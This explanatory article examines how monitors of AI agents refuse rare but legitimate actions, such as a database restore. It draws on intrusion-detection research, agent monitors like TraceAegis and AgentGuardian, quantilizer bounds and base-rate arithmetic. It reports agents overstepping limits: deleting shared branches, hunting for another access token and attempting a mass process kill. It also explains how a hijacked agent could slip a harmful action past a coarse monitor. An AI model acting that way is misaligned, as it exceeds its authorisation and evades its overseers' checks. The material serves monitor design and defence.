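# When an AI Agent's Monitor Refuses a Legitimate but Rare Action

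## What is a legitimate but rare action, and who refuses it?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools. A person or organisation, called the agent's principal, sets the goal, usually in ordinary language, and the agent plans and takes the steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among agents' tools. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), agents differ from earlier generative models in that they can act, with direct effects on the systems they connect to. An agent's mistake can therefore do damage such as deleting a database.

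A monitor can keep an agent from doing damage by allowing what the agent has usually done and refusing everything else. But it will then also refuse legitimate actions that are rare. For example, companies seldom restore a database from backup or move all their traffic to a spare data centre, and when they do, they tend to be in a hurry.

### Tool calls and monitors

An agent acts on files and servers by writing a short structured request, known as a tool call, which ordinary software carries out. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026), a paper on controlling such systems, describes a tool call as the name of a tool, its arguments (say, which server to restart) and context such as earlier calls. Because the request exists as text before anything happens, other software can inspect it first.

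A monitor is software that checks each action an agent proposes and then allows it, refuses it or refers it to someone else for a decision, usually a person. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* adds a fourth outcome, in which the monitor rewrites the action before it runs, for example to remove confidential text.

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, implements all three basic outcomes as allow, ask and deny rules. The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. So if a user denies every command that controls Amazon's cloud services but allows the one harmless command that lists stored files, the program still refuses to list them. Because the program enforces these rules outside the model, a prompt that changes what the agent attempts has no effect on what the program permits.

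Monitoring is one of two broad ways to limit the damage an agent can do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* contrasts supervising what an agent does with restricting what it is able to do, with measures such as sealed-off virtual machines and limits on network traffic. Containment by past behaviour falls between the two, because the monitor checks each action as it comes but in effect restricts the agent to what it happened to do before.

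### Three grounds for refusal

The simplest reason for a refusal is a fixed rule that forbids the action. Typical examples in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) are monitors that deny any money transfer above a set amount, restrict the agent to a list of tools chosen for the task, or require the user's confirmation before any deletion. According to the paper, most defences that ship with agents are of this kind. Such rules are predictable, but someone has to anticipate the danger and write it down.

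The second ground for refusal is that the action is unusual. In frequency-based containment, the monitor compares each new action with a baseline, a record of past normal behaviour, and refuses or holds whatever is uncommon in it, so nobody needs to list the dangers. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) describes a clear research example, a "behavioral firewall" for agents that follow structured workflows. The firewall takes a record of tool calls from runs already verified as benign, then permits only the sequences of calls and ranges of arguments that fit the record.

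Commercial platforms apply the same idea more loosely. Microsoft Entra ID Protection, which guards accounts and identities, builds a baseline of each agent's normal activity. One warning sign Microsoft lists is "unfamiliar resource access", meaning that the agent has accessed resources it does not usually use. These detections run after the event, so they do not stop the call itself. The refusal comes later and applies to the whole agent, through a ready-made Microsoft policy that blocks any agent the product rates as high risk.

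AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, official guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends the harsher step of automatically revoking an agent's credentials when it strays far enough from its baseline. Customers should choose measurements that suit each agent, such as outgoing email volume for a support agent or commands executed for a coding agent. Automated steps should save the agent's current state for investigators and then revoke its credentials, within minutes and without waiting for a person. AWS suggests requiring more than one person to authorize the agent's return.

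The third ground is that a reviewer judges the action to be unauthorized. The reviewer can be a person but is now often a second AI model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and decides whether the user authorized the action. In one incident behind the design, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a separate line of work in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode would block this command regardless of how often agents delete branches, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

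Real products mix these grounds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "hard denies" that operate alongside the reviewing model. Auto mode is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

It is still useful to distinguish the grounds for refusal, because different things resolve them. If the monitor refuses an action for lack of authorization, the principal's approval resolves the question immediately. But approval doesn't make an action less rare, so a monitor that looks only at how often the action normally occurs will keep refusing it even if everyone in the company has approved it.

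### Rare is not the same as harmful

Frequency-based containment takes its central assumption from intrusion detection, the field of computer security concerned with finding break-ins. In 1987 Dorothy Denning proposed that "security violations could be detected from abnormal patterns of system usage". Gates and Taylor (2006) argued in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* that on networks, attacks can look normal and abnormal activity can be harmless.

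Many unusual events are not malicious. Gates and Taylor cite a 1990 study that traced anomalies on a computer science department's network to a flood of broadcast messages, a malfunctioning "babbling" machine, a new network protocol and a graduate student's project. They also cite a 2005 study that sorted unusual traffic into eight classes, only four of which were potentially malicious. The other four included outages and very large transfers between two points. A company that restores a big database from a distant backup during a failure would produce both at once.

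Meanwhile, if scanning counts as an attack, attacks can be normal traffic. On one arbitrarily chosen day, outside machines scanning the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory made about 8 million connection attempts, more than twice the number of incoming connections the laboratory successfully established.

Gates and Taylor were writing about networks, and they allowed that Denning's assumption may have been right for a single computer in 1987. An agent with a narrow job is arguably closer to that single computer than to the open internet, so their argument applies only in part. More recent work on command lines, Gelman and Bergeron's *Sophos AI at Black Hat USA ’25*, is closer to the agent's case. They searched about 50 million distinct commands a day from real customers' machines for anomalies, and found the search most useful for finding a very varied collection of harmless commands. They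 suggest that detectors mistake rare and complicated valid commands for malicious ones because the harmless examples used in training are mostly frequent and simple.

Microsoft's product lets an administrator who investigates a flagged agent record this situation as a "benign true positive", meaning that the agent did behave unusually but no harm was intended, and the system should keep flagging such behaviour. The administrator can instead mark the agent as safe, so that the system avoids flagging similar activity.

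Whether an action is harmful is also a separate question from whether it is authorized. Restoring a database overwrites its current contents, so a company may authorize a restore knowing that it will lose the last few hours of orders. Anthropic describes an agent that met a login error and began searching configuration files for another access token it could use. That search might well have broken nothing, but auto mode would block it because the tokens could belong to a different task.

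An action is legitimate if the task needs it and the principal has authorized it or would authorize it if asked. The same action can be legitimate in one place and not in another. Gates and Taylor point out, for example, that file-sharing traffic might be unremarkable at a university and forbidden on a military network. Whether the principal would authorize an action if asked is hard to check, because a log of past calls doesn't record how the principal would answer a question nobody has asked.

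Frequency and legitimacy therefore vary separately, which gives four combinations.

| | Legitimate | Not legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | Restarting a web service that has run short of memory | Pushing a team's private code to a public repository, with the same command that developers use all day |
| **Rare** | Restoring the customer database from an offsite backup | Killing processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and queuing deletions that would destroy other people's running jobs |

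Both examples in the right-hand column come from Anthropic's account of auto mode. The code push is a general hazard that Anthropic designed its checks to catch, though the same push is routine if it goes to the team's own repository. An agent inside Anthropic actually attempted the mass shutdown before the monitor stopped it.

A monitor that judges actions only by frequency can distinguish the rows of this table but not the columns. It handles the restart and the mass shutdown correctly. It wrongly refuses the restore, and it lets the leak through, at least if its baseline records the command but not the destination.

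Refusing the restore is a wrong refusal, or false positive. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate actions that the monitor refuses. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful or unauthorized actions, such as the leak, that it lets through. The base rate is the share of all attempted actions that are harmful or unauthorized. Precision is the share of refusals that were right. People often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of refusals that were wrong (one minus precision), but the false-positive rate is a fraction of all legitimate actions, not of all refusals. A monitor that refuses very few legitimate actions can still be wrong most of the times it refuses, if harmful actions are even rarer.

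### A database restore during an outage

The restore in the table comes from a constructed example, which I use from here on. A company's operations agent keeps its servers running and makes 2,000 tool calls a day. The agent's monitor has a baseline of 10,000 calls, or five days of work, in which the agent read logs, checked that services were healthy and occasionally restarted one. Then an outage destroys the customer database, and the agent has to restore it from an offsite backup, which it has never done. The monitor finds no such call in the baseline and refuses the restore.

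The company and its outage are fictional, but agents with this job exist. Microsoft sells one called Azure SRE Agent, which can run any command in Azure's command-line tool. According to Microsoft, the agent runs read-only commands immediately, but in review mode it needs approval for commands that change something. In a sample exchange from Microsoft, the agent finds that a production service is slow because it lacks memory, proposes a restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime and waits for an administrator to approve or deny the restart. In autonomous mode, it restarts the service and reports afterwards.

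Microsoft advises starting in review mode, watching the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and then letting the agent act autonomously on the patterns that administrators consistently approve. This is sensible, but it means people build the baseline by hand. Few companies lose a database in any given month, so a database restore is unlikely to be among those patterns.

The monitor in the example had reason to refuse. Going by the calls alone, an agent accessed a storage site it had never used before, pulled a complete copy of the customer data across the network and tried to overwrite the production database. A hijacked agent could make much the same calls, and they closely match Microsoft's description of unfamiliar resource access, which Microsoft warns can mean an attacker is after sensitive resources.

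A monitor cannot safely approve an action just because the agent says the case is special. In the example, the agent could truthfully reply that there is an outage. But an agent could write the same sentence after mistaking a slow database for a lost one, or because of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Anthropic therefore strips the agent's own prose out of what auto mode's reviewing model reads, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision.

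The opposite policy is never to allow exceptions. Anthropic built something like this in the first version of Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work. The agent ran entirely inside a virtual machine, and no component outside it could grant an exception. The company reasoned that a typical office worker cannot be expected to judge a technical command, so the boundary had to be absolute. This policy does little harm when an assistant edits documents in one folder, but in the operations agent's case it leaves the customer database down.

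The timing makes this worse. A restore is rare because the failures that call for it are rare, so a monitor that never makes exceptions blocks it when it matters most. If rare actions came at random times, refusing them would be little more than a steady nuisance. Whether this restore is legitimate depends on whether the company wants it now, and neither the baseline nor the agent's word can establish that.

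## How does a monitor turn rarity into a refusal?

A frequency-based monitor decides by counting. Implementations differ, but most follow five steps.

1. The monitor records the agent's tool calls during a period that its operators believe to be free of attacks.
2. It reduces each call to a type, which might consist of the tool, the target, the kind of argument and the call that came just before.
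3. It counts how often each type occurs in the record.
4. When the agent proposes a new call, the monitor scores it by the count for its type, or for the sequence of calls that it would complete.
5. If the score falls below a threshold, the monitor refuses the call or holds it.

Suppose 12 of the 10,000 calls in the operations agent's baseline restarted a service. The estimated frequency of restarts is then 0.0012. With a threshold of 0.001, the monitor allows any type of call that it has recorded at least ten times. It therefore allows the restart and refuses the restore, which has a count of zero. It would also refuse a type of call that the agent had made nine times without trouble.

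Many monitors use the logarithm of the frequency so that they can add up the scores of several calls. Zero has no logarithm, so designers usually add a small constant to every count, which statisticians call smoothing. If there are 50 types and the designer adds one to each count, the restore's estimated frequency rises from zero to 1 in 10,050. Adding a tenth instead gives about 1 in 100,000. Neither number reflects how often companies restore databases, because the designer's choice of constant determines the score for a type that the agent has never used.

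Scoring sequences works the same way, except that the monitor counts how often one call followed another. If all 12 restarts came straight after a memory check, then a restart straight after reading a customer's email has a frequency of zero, even though restarts are familiar. Scoring sequences helps against a hijacked agent that misuses ordinary tools, but it also makes many more legitimate actions look new. Fifty types can form 2,500 ordered pairs and 125,000 ordered triples, and the baseline has only 10,000 calls to cover them.

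The second step, choosing the types, matters at least as much as the threshold. Here is how three descriptions of the same calls would change what is new to the operations agent's monitor:

| What the monitor records | Restore the customer database | Delete the customer database | Read a log on a server added this morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool only ("run a shell command") | Common | Common | Common |
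| Tool and operation ("read a log") | New | New | Common |
| Tool, operation and exact target ("read the log on server 41") | New | New | New |

With the coarsest description, the monitor allows every action. With the finest, it wrongly refuses actions whenever the company adds a server. The middle description looks about right, but the monitor still gives the restore and the deletion the same verdict, as it does in every row.

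### Tests on programs and people

*An Intrusion-Detection Model*, Denning's 1987 paper, describes most of this procedure. The proposed system logs who did what to which object, builds a statistical profile for each kind of activity, and reports departures from that profile. One test flags any measurement more than a set number of standard deviations from its average. Another checks the order of events and flags any event that rarely follows the one before it. Denning proposed the model but reported no detection rates.

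In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues applied the idea to programs. They recorded system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, such as opening or reading a file. They kept only the order of the calls, not their arguments. Their monitor slides a short window along the record and notes which calls follow which, and at what distance.

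The paper's worked example has a normal run of eight calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. Pairing each call with up to three calls that follow it gives 18 pairs to check. If a later run has "open" in place of the second "mmap", four of its 18 pairs are missing from the record, a mismatch of 22%.

Forrest and colleagues tested the method mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 artificial messages, which generated over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct entries in the database. Almost nothing new appeared after roughly the first 3,000 calls. The method would not be feasible without this regularity.

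They then ran known attacks, and with their longest window, the successful ones on sendmail and a printing program produced mismatches of 0.3% to 5.3%. They also tried a harmless fault, in which two email accounts forward messages to each other forever, and it scored 2.3%. That was higher than one successful attack on sendmail (0.3%) and one of the four runs of another (1.7%). Forrest and colleagues wanted to detect such faults, but ideally with lower scores than attacks. They set no threshold, so the study gives no false-alarm rate.

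They also built an unusually thorough baseline that included bounced mail, forwarded mail and automatic vacation replies, because any normal variation they left out would later look like an attack. A company could similarly rehearse a database restore while its agent's monitor is still learning.

Whether one rehearsal is enough depends on how the monitor treats things it has seen only a few times. Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter tested this in *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (1999). Their simpler method, stide, counts a sequence of six system calls as a mismatch only if it never occurred in training. A variant, t-stide, also counts sequences that made up less than 0.001% of the training data. For sendmail, with 2.3 million training calls, a sequence could occur about 20 times and still count as a mismatch under t-stide. Both methods raise an alarm when enough of the last 20 sequences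 are mismatches.

At their chosen thresholds, both methods detected 96.9% of intrusions on average, missing only two recordings of a tampered login program. But t-stide, which penalizes rare sequences as well as new ones, had consistently worse false-alarm rates than the other methods in the study, with no gain in detection. Warrender and colleagues suggest that this is because a few sequences can dominate a record. A screen-locking program in their data repeated the same five calls for two days, which made its other normal behaviour look negligible by comparison. An agent that polls a health check every minute would likewise make its other actions look negligible.

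This is fairly good evidence that "never seen" is a better ground for refusal than "seldom seen", at least for programs. Refusing only what has never been seen would allow a rehearsed restore, but it wouldn't help with an unrehearsed one.

The researchers also found that a hidden Markov model, a far more elaborate statistical method, was the most accurate on average, but it took about two months to train on the largest dataset, while the others took a few hours. Stide was nearly as accurate. False-alarm rates varied more between programs than between methods. The printing program had more false alarms in a fifteen-month recording at one university than in a two-week recording at another, and the researchers speculate that the network and users' behavior changed more over the longer period. A company that tests its agent monitor for only two weeks may therefore underestimate its false-alarm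 rate.

People are much less regular than programs. Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001) collected 15,000 commands from each of about 70 Unix users for *Computer Intrusion*. They treated 50 users as victims and inserted stretches of commands from the other 20 into their records, to imitate someone using a stolen account. Almost half of the distinct commands in the training data were each used by only one person, so it was evidently normal to have a few commands that nobody else used, although these made up only 3% of what people typed.

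The "uniqueness" test from Schonlau and colleagues scores commands in blocks of 100. A command the user has never used before raises the score, and raises it more if few other users have used it. Familiar commands lower the score. The test missed 60.6% of the blocks typed by impostors and raised false alarms on 1.4% of the honest ones, against a target of 1%. It was still the best of the six methods at false-alarm rates from 1% to 5%. A method based on which command followed which missed only 30.7%, but with 6.7% false alarms. Schonlau and colleagues call their setup a worst case, since the impostors were ordinary users doing ordinary work. To protect users' privacy, they recorded only the names of commands and not the arguments, so the monitor could not distinguish deleting a scratch file from deleting something important.

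This test is much less likely to flag an isolated rare action than a monitor that judges each call separately. One unfamiliar command can add at most 0.01 to a block's score, and the alarm threshold was about 0.232, so a block needed at least 24 unfamiliar commands to set off an alarm. A single restore in the middle of routine work would have passed, and so would a single deletion. Stide is more sensitive because one unseen call makes six overlapping sequences unfamiliar, which was enough to reach the threshold in the published comparison.

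Agent monitors could borrow the idea of counting how many other users have used a command. If agents at half of a vendor's customers had restored a database before, the uniqueness test would give an agent's first restore half the weight of an action that no agent had ever taken.

A monitor can also respond to a low score by delaying an action instead of refusing it. Somayaji (2002), in *Operating System Stability and Security through Process Homeostasis*, built a Linux extension that watches short sequences of system calls and slows a program down when its behaviour becomes unusual. For the restore, a few minutes' delay would be far better than a refusal, provided someone used the time to check.

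### Two monitors for AI agents

AI agents fall between sendmail and the Unix users. Their tools are fixed, but a language model chooses which to call and with what arguments. Recent monitors therefore learn both the order of calls and the conditions under which each call makes sense.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that needs only the log of tool calls, with their inputs and outputs, and no access to the agent's instructions or reasoning. The monitor first sorts the tools into levels according to the order in which the agent calls them. For example, one test agent that advises patients which hospital department to visit fetches a list of valid symptoms, then asks for suitable departments, then collects a checklist from each department. The monitor puts orthopaedics and psychiatry on the same level because the agent may consult them in either order. It therefore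 does not refuse a harmless change of order, which is a common source of false alarms in simpler sequence methods.

A language model then writes rules from the recorded runs, for example, that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. When a new run arrives, TraceAegis first checks the order of calls. If the order is familiar, a language model checks whether the conditions match the rules. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails the second check even though the order of calls is normal.

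Liu and colleagues built two datasets, one for the hospital agent and one for an agent that submits purchase requests, each with 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal runs. With its two best language models, TraceAegis caught 93% to 97% of the abnormal runs. The published precision, recall and accuracy figures imply that it wrongly flagged 10 to 23 of 300 benign runs, or about 3% to 8%. In a separate exercise at a technology company, it caught 132 of 140 runs in which testers had tampered with the sequence of calls.

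The language model that merges the rules is instructed to keep conditions that appear in most examples and remove outliers, which works against rare cases. If a hospital's agent had once correctly sent a patient with jaw pain to cardiology, the model could discard that example as an outlier. The monitor would then flag the next such referral, even though it had already observed a legitimate one.

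*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) generates explicit access rules instead. During a staging phase, users run the agent on valid tasks and the system records the runs. From these it builds a graph that lets one tool follow another only if it did so in a recorded run. It also groups similar inputs and writes a text pattern for each group, plus limits on input length, processing time and hours of operation. A call must satisfy both the graph and one of the rules for that tool. Before the system writes its rules, operators can also drop rare inputs from the record by setting a minimum frequency or reviewing the inputs manually.

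One published rule allows a research assistant's file-reading tool to run only between 07:33 and 20:25, because those were the earliest and latest times in the record. In the evaluation, other numerical limits could stretch to twice the learned value, but the hours could not. A similar rule for the operations agent would refuse a restore at 3 a.m. even if the agent had rehearsed it every afternoon for a week.

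The same rule shows how hard it is to pick the right level of detail automatically. The paper describes the rule's text pattern as restricting the agent to two folders, but the printed pattern ends with an alternative that matches any file name without spaces, so it would admit every text file. For another tool, the system wrote a pattern from 10 recorded runs that accepted practically any text, and a much narrower one from 60 runs. More data made this monitor stricter, whereas a monitor that simply lists previously observed behavior becomes more permissive with more data.

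Abaev and colleagues tested AgentGuardian on two applications, a research assistant and an IT support agent, after recording 60 benign runs of each. The test set had 80 benign runs and 20 with malicious or misleading input. AgentGuardian caught 18 of the 20, missing two on the IT support agent. It also refused 8 of the 80 benign runs, or 10%. Four of these had very long inputs, up to five times the expected length, or took up to ten times as long as expected. The other four followed legitimate sequences of steps that were missing from the 60 recorded runs. None of the eight refusals came from a wrongly rejected input value.

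Both causes would apply to the restore, which takes far longer than reading a log and follows a sequence that isn't in the baseline. The 10% figure probably understates the problem for rare actions, because the researchers created their benign runs by varying the inputs to represent typical use. The detection figure is also uncertain. Two misses in 20 violations are compatible with a true miss rate between about 1% and 32%, and some of the published examples are crude, such as an email address with two @ signs.

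Six more benign tasks failed because the agent's language model invented file names or proposed irrelevant tools, and AgentGuardian flagged them. Abaev and colleagues count these separately from wrong refusals, which seems fair. Catching these errors is also a benefit of the method, because no one had to predict that the agent would make up a file.

### The case for judging by frequency

The best practical argument for frequency-based containment is that it needs no list of bad actions, so attackers cannot search for harmful actions that the list omits. Some of the tampered runs at the technology company contained no suspicious text, only a report step moved ahead of the verification step. A monitor that checks for the usual order catches this and needs no information about the attack. The approach takes few resources and works quite well for an agent that does the same narrow job thousands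 of times.

*Quantilizers*, a 2016 paper by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor (not the Taylor of Gates and Taylor), also gives a mathematical argument and proposes an agent called a quantilizer. An agent that always picks the highest-scoring action may pick something bizarre and harmful that its designers forgot to penalize. A quantilizer instead starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those careful human operators take. It ranks those actions by how useful they appear, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from that fraction in proportion to the original probabilities.

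Write γ(a) for the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Keeping a fraction q and rescaling it so that the probabilities again add up to one multiplies each of them by at most 1/q. So for every action

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and summing over all actions gives

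Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of the trusted distribution. If careful operators cause $10 of damage per action on average and q is 1/100, the quantilizer causes at most $1,000 per action on average. The proof holds for any measure of harm, including one that nobody has thought of. Taylor also showed that no other way of choosing actions has higher expected usefulness while giving the same guarantee for every kind of harm.

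The first inequality also limits how often the agent can take a rare action that is useful. If a restore has probability 1 in 100,000 in the trusted distribution and q is 1/100, the quantilizer restores the database at most 1 time in 1,000 and does something more common the rest of the time. This limit holds however badly the company needs the restore, because usefulness only decides whether an action is in the best fraction. To get a restore even half the time, the company would have to lower q to 1/50,000, and the guarantee would then allow 50,000 times the operators' average harm, or $500,000 per action. If an action has probability zero in the trusted distribution, the quantilizer never takes it, whatever the value of q.

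Nearly the same proof works for a monitor with a threshold, although a quantilizer chooses actions and a monitor only vetoes them. Suppose the monitor allows an action a only if its baseline probability, γ(a), is at least t. A hijacked agent could take the worst allowed action with probability 1, which is still at most γ(a)/t. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/t times that of the baseline. A threshold of 1 in 1,000 limits expected harm to 1,000 times the baseline's. Letting the restore through requires a threshold of 1 in 100,000, which raises that limit to 100,000 times.

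This guarantee holds even against an agent that may be hostile, and I know of no equally simple guarantee for a list of forbidden actions.

The bound holds only if the baseline reflects the true probabilities and all calls of one type are about equally harmful. If the type "push code" covers both the team's own repository and a public one, a hijacked agent can choose the public one every time, and the bound fails.

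Long tasks also weaken the guarantee. If a quantilizer with q at 1/100 chooses each of five steps separately, the factors of 100 multiply, and the bound on expected harm becomes ten billion times the expected harm of the trusted distribution. Choosing among whole plans avoids this, but then a plan that includes a restore is as rare as the restore itself.

The guarantee also depends on what the trusted distribution would do in the same situation. After the customer database is gone, an agent following its baseline behavior would keep reading logs and restarting services. If that costs the company $50,000 an hour in lost business, the guaranteed limit for a quantilizer with q at 1/100 is 100 times that, or $5 million an hour.

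A better comparison would be with what competent engineers do after losing a database, when a restore is routine. A monitor could in principle count actions separately for each kind of situation, so that a restore would be rare on an ordinary day and common during an outage. But the operations agent's five-day baseline contains no outage, so its monitor has no data on which actions are common during one.

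## How many refusals will be wrong?

The operations agent's monitor will refuse many calls besides the database restore. How many of those refusals are wrong depends on how often legitimate work produces a type of call missing from the baseline, and on how often the agent attempts something harmful. The company can estimate how often new types of call appear from its existing log, but it has to guess the rate of harmful calls. Unless harmful calls are quite common, most refusals will be wrong.

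### How often a legitimate call is new

Suppose the monitor classifies each call by its tool, operation and target, and refuses only types that never occurred in the baseline. This gives a few hundred types, 120 of which occurred exactly once in the baseline's 10,000 calls. For example, the agent might have checked a particular certificate's expiry date only once.

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next call will be of a new type is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of logged calls. For this log it is 120 / 10,000, or 1.2%. At 2,000 calls a day, the monitor would refuse about 24 calls a day for being new.

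The calls in a log provide evidence about calls missing from it because each logged call can be treated as if it were missing. Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, points out that the estimate amounts to leaving out one call at a time. When one call is removed, the other 9,999 lack its type if and only if that type occurs exactly once in the full log. Removing each call in turn gives 120 "new" calls in 10,000 trials.

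The method comes from wartime codebreaking. According to McAllester and Schapire's *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, users of the German navy's Enigma machine picked three-letter sequences from a book that listed them all in random order. They tended to pick sequences that someone had already used, such as the one at the top of a page where the binding had creased. Alan Turing wanted to estimate the probability that the current, unknown sequence had been used before. I. J. Good, who worked with Turing during the war, published the analysis in 1953.

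The algebra is short. Let p be the true probability of a type of call and m the number of logged calls. The type is missing from the log with probability (1 − p)^m, so the expected chance that the next call is new is

Σ p (1 − p)^m,

summed over all types. The expected value of the Good–Turing estimate is

Σ p (1 − p)^(m−1).

The two differ only in the exponent, so the estimate is too high on average, by at most 1/m, which is 0.01 percentage points for this log.

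Any single estimate can still be off by more than that. McAllester and Schapire proved an upper limit that holds whatever the true frequencies are. For this log, it gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 10.4%, or 208 calls a day. The limit is this high because it has to cover the worst case. Ordinary counting error would usually shift the 1.2% estimate by no more than two or three tenths of a percentage point.

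A similar formula works for monitors that require more than one earlier example. If 30 types occurred exactly twice, the chance that the next call belongs to a type seen once is about 2 × 30 / 10,000, or 0.6%. A monitor that requires two earlier examples would refuse these calls as well as the 1.2% that belong to types never seen, for a total of 1.8% of calls, or 36 a day.

The proofs assume that calls are independent draws from fixed probabilities, but an agent's calls are not. If the agent replaced a certificate once last week and made eight identical calls while doing it, that type of call doesn't count as seen once, even though the whole job was new that day, so the estimate is too low. A company can reduce this error by leaving out one whole task at a time and counting how many of that task's calls appear nowhere else in the log.

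The 24 a day is also an average over days like those in the baseline. New calls come in clusters, and an outage is likely to produce a large cluster.

### Longer logs and changing work

Collecting more data helps, but slowly. If the number of different types grows with the square root of the number of logged calls, roughly as vocabulary grows in long English texts, then the rate of new types is the slope of that curve and is inversely proportional to the square root of the log's length. Ten times the data divides the rate by √10, or about 3.2. A log of 100,000 calls, which takes 50 days to collect, would reduce the 24 refusals a day to about 7.6. Reducing them to one a day would take 5.76 million calls, or nearly eight years of the agent's work.

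Square-root growth is an assumption, and it is far too pessimistic for some software. The mail program that Forrest and colleagues recorded produced almost nothing new after its first 3,000 system calls. An agent that fills in the same form all day might behave like that, but one that fixes whatever breaks probably won't.

A log may need to be even longer to include a particular rare action. If the company restores its database once every two years on average, a five-day baseline has less than a 1% chance of including a restore. The log would have to cover about six years for a 95% chance of including one.

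The company could instead add each new type to the baseline after a person approves it. After a month, the agent would be down to about nine refusals a day, under the same square-root assumption. A person has to approve each type because an attacker could get harmful calls added to the baseline if the monitor updated it automatically.

All of this assumes the agent's work stays the same. When the company gives the agent a new tool, every call to that tool is new, however long the log is. If 2% of the agent's calls go to the new tool, the monitor refuses another 40 calls a day until someone updates the baseline. That is more than the Good–Turing estimate for all refusals.

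People who monitor networks have the same trouble. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organization's systems for attacks. One described a sudden flood of unusual network traffic. The networking team, who sat next to the security team, had no idea what it was. The traffic came from a new security tool somebody had installed without telling the security team. Another interviewee said that customers often learn that one of their own servers has changed only when the security team asks why it has gone quiet.

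### Why most refusals are wrong

The 1.2% is in effect the monitor's false-positive rate. The monitor's precision, the share of its refusals that are right, also depends on how many calls are harmful.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the operations agent's calls is harmful and that the monitor catches 80% of those. The agent then attempts 0.2 harmful calls a day, or one every five days, and the monitor stops 0.16 of them. On the same average day, it refuses 24 legitimate calls. Bayes' rule gives the precision:

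precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f),

where b is the base rate, d is the share of harmful calls that the monitor catches and f is the false-positive rate. With these numbers, the precision is 0.66%. There are about 150 wrong refusals for every right one.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this calculation for computer security. Axelsson imagined a site whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day each leave traces in ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches 70% of intrusions, which Axelsson considered more realistic, 58% of its alarms are real at the same false-alarm rate. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2%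 are real, even if it catches every intrusion.

Axelsson acknowledged that these numbers were assumptions, but the general result doesn't depend on them. When harmful events are rare, lowering the false-alarm rate improves precision far more than catching more of the harmful events does. If the operations agent's monitor caught every harmful call, its precision would rise only from 0.66% to 0.83%.

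The next table shows the precision of a monitor that catches 80% of harmful calls, for different base rates and false-positive rates.

| Share of calls that are harmful | 1.2% of legitimate calls refused | 0.4% refused | 0.01% refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 40% | 67% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 17% | 89% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% | 2% | 44% |

Nobody knows which row a typical agent belongs in. An agent that reads web pages and email from strangers could face frequent prompt injection and belong near the top. The operations agent mostly reads its own company's logs, so it seems more likely to belong in the bottom row.

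The monitor would need a false-positive rate of about 0.008%, or one wrong refusal every six days, for half of its refusals to be right at the lowest base rate. Under the square-root assumption, the company could reach that rate by recording 225 million calls, which would take the agent about 300 years.

Axelsson's longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared the requirement of 1 in 100,000 with published test results. Several detectors had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. A few came close, including the hidden Markov model that Warrender and colleagues tested. Axelsson also doubted that the largest evaluation of the time, sponsored by the US military research agency DARPA, gave realistic false-alarm rates. The detectors caught far fewer attacks when the attacks were new, but they raised no more false alarms. Axelsson suspected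 that this was because the testers had changed the attacks but not the ordinary traffic. Tests of agent monitors can easily have the same flaw, because it is much easier to invent new attacks than new, realistic examples of legitimate work.

A monitor with low precision can still be useful. The one in the example reduces the harmful calls that get through from one every five days to one every 25 days. If a harmful call could destroy the company, 150 wrong refusals might be acceptable. But the engineer who looks at a refusal, and anyone who designs what happens after it, should expect the refusal to be wrong.

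### Errors add up over long tasks

People who give an agent a job care whether the job gets done, and a job can take hundreds of calls. If the monitor wrongly refuses a share f of legitimate calls and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong refusal in n calls is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

Anthropic reports a false-positive rate of 0.4% per call for auto mode. At that rate, a task of 200 calls has a 55% chance of at least one wrong refusal. At the operations agent's rate of 1.2%, the chance is 91%. To keep the chance below 5%, the monitor could wrongly refuse no more than about 1 call in 3,900.

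So it matters whether a published error rate is per call or per task. AgentGuardian's 10% was per run. If each run had ten calls, that would be only about 1% per call, but the same monitor would interrupt most tasks of 200 calls.

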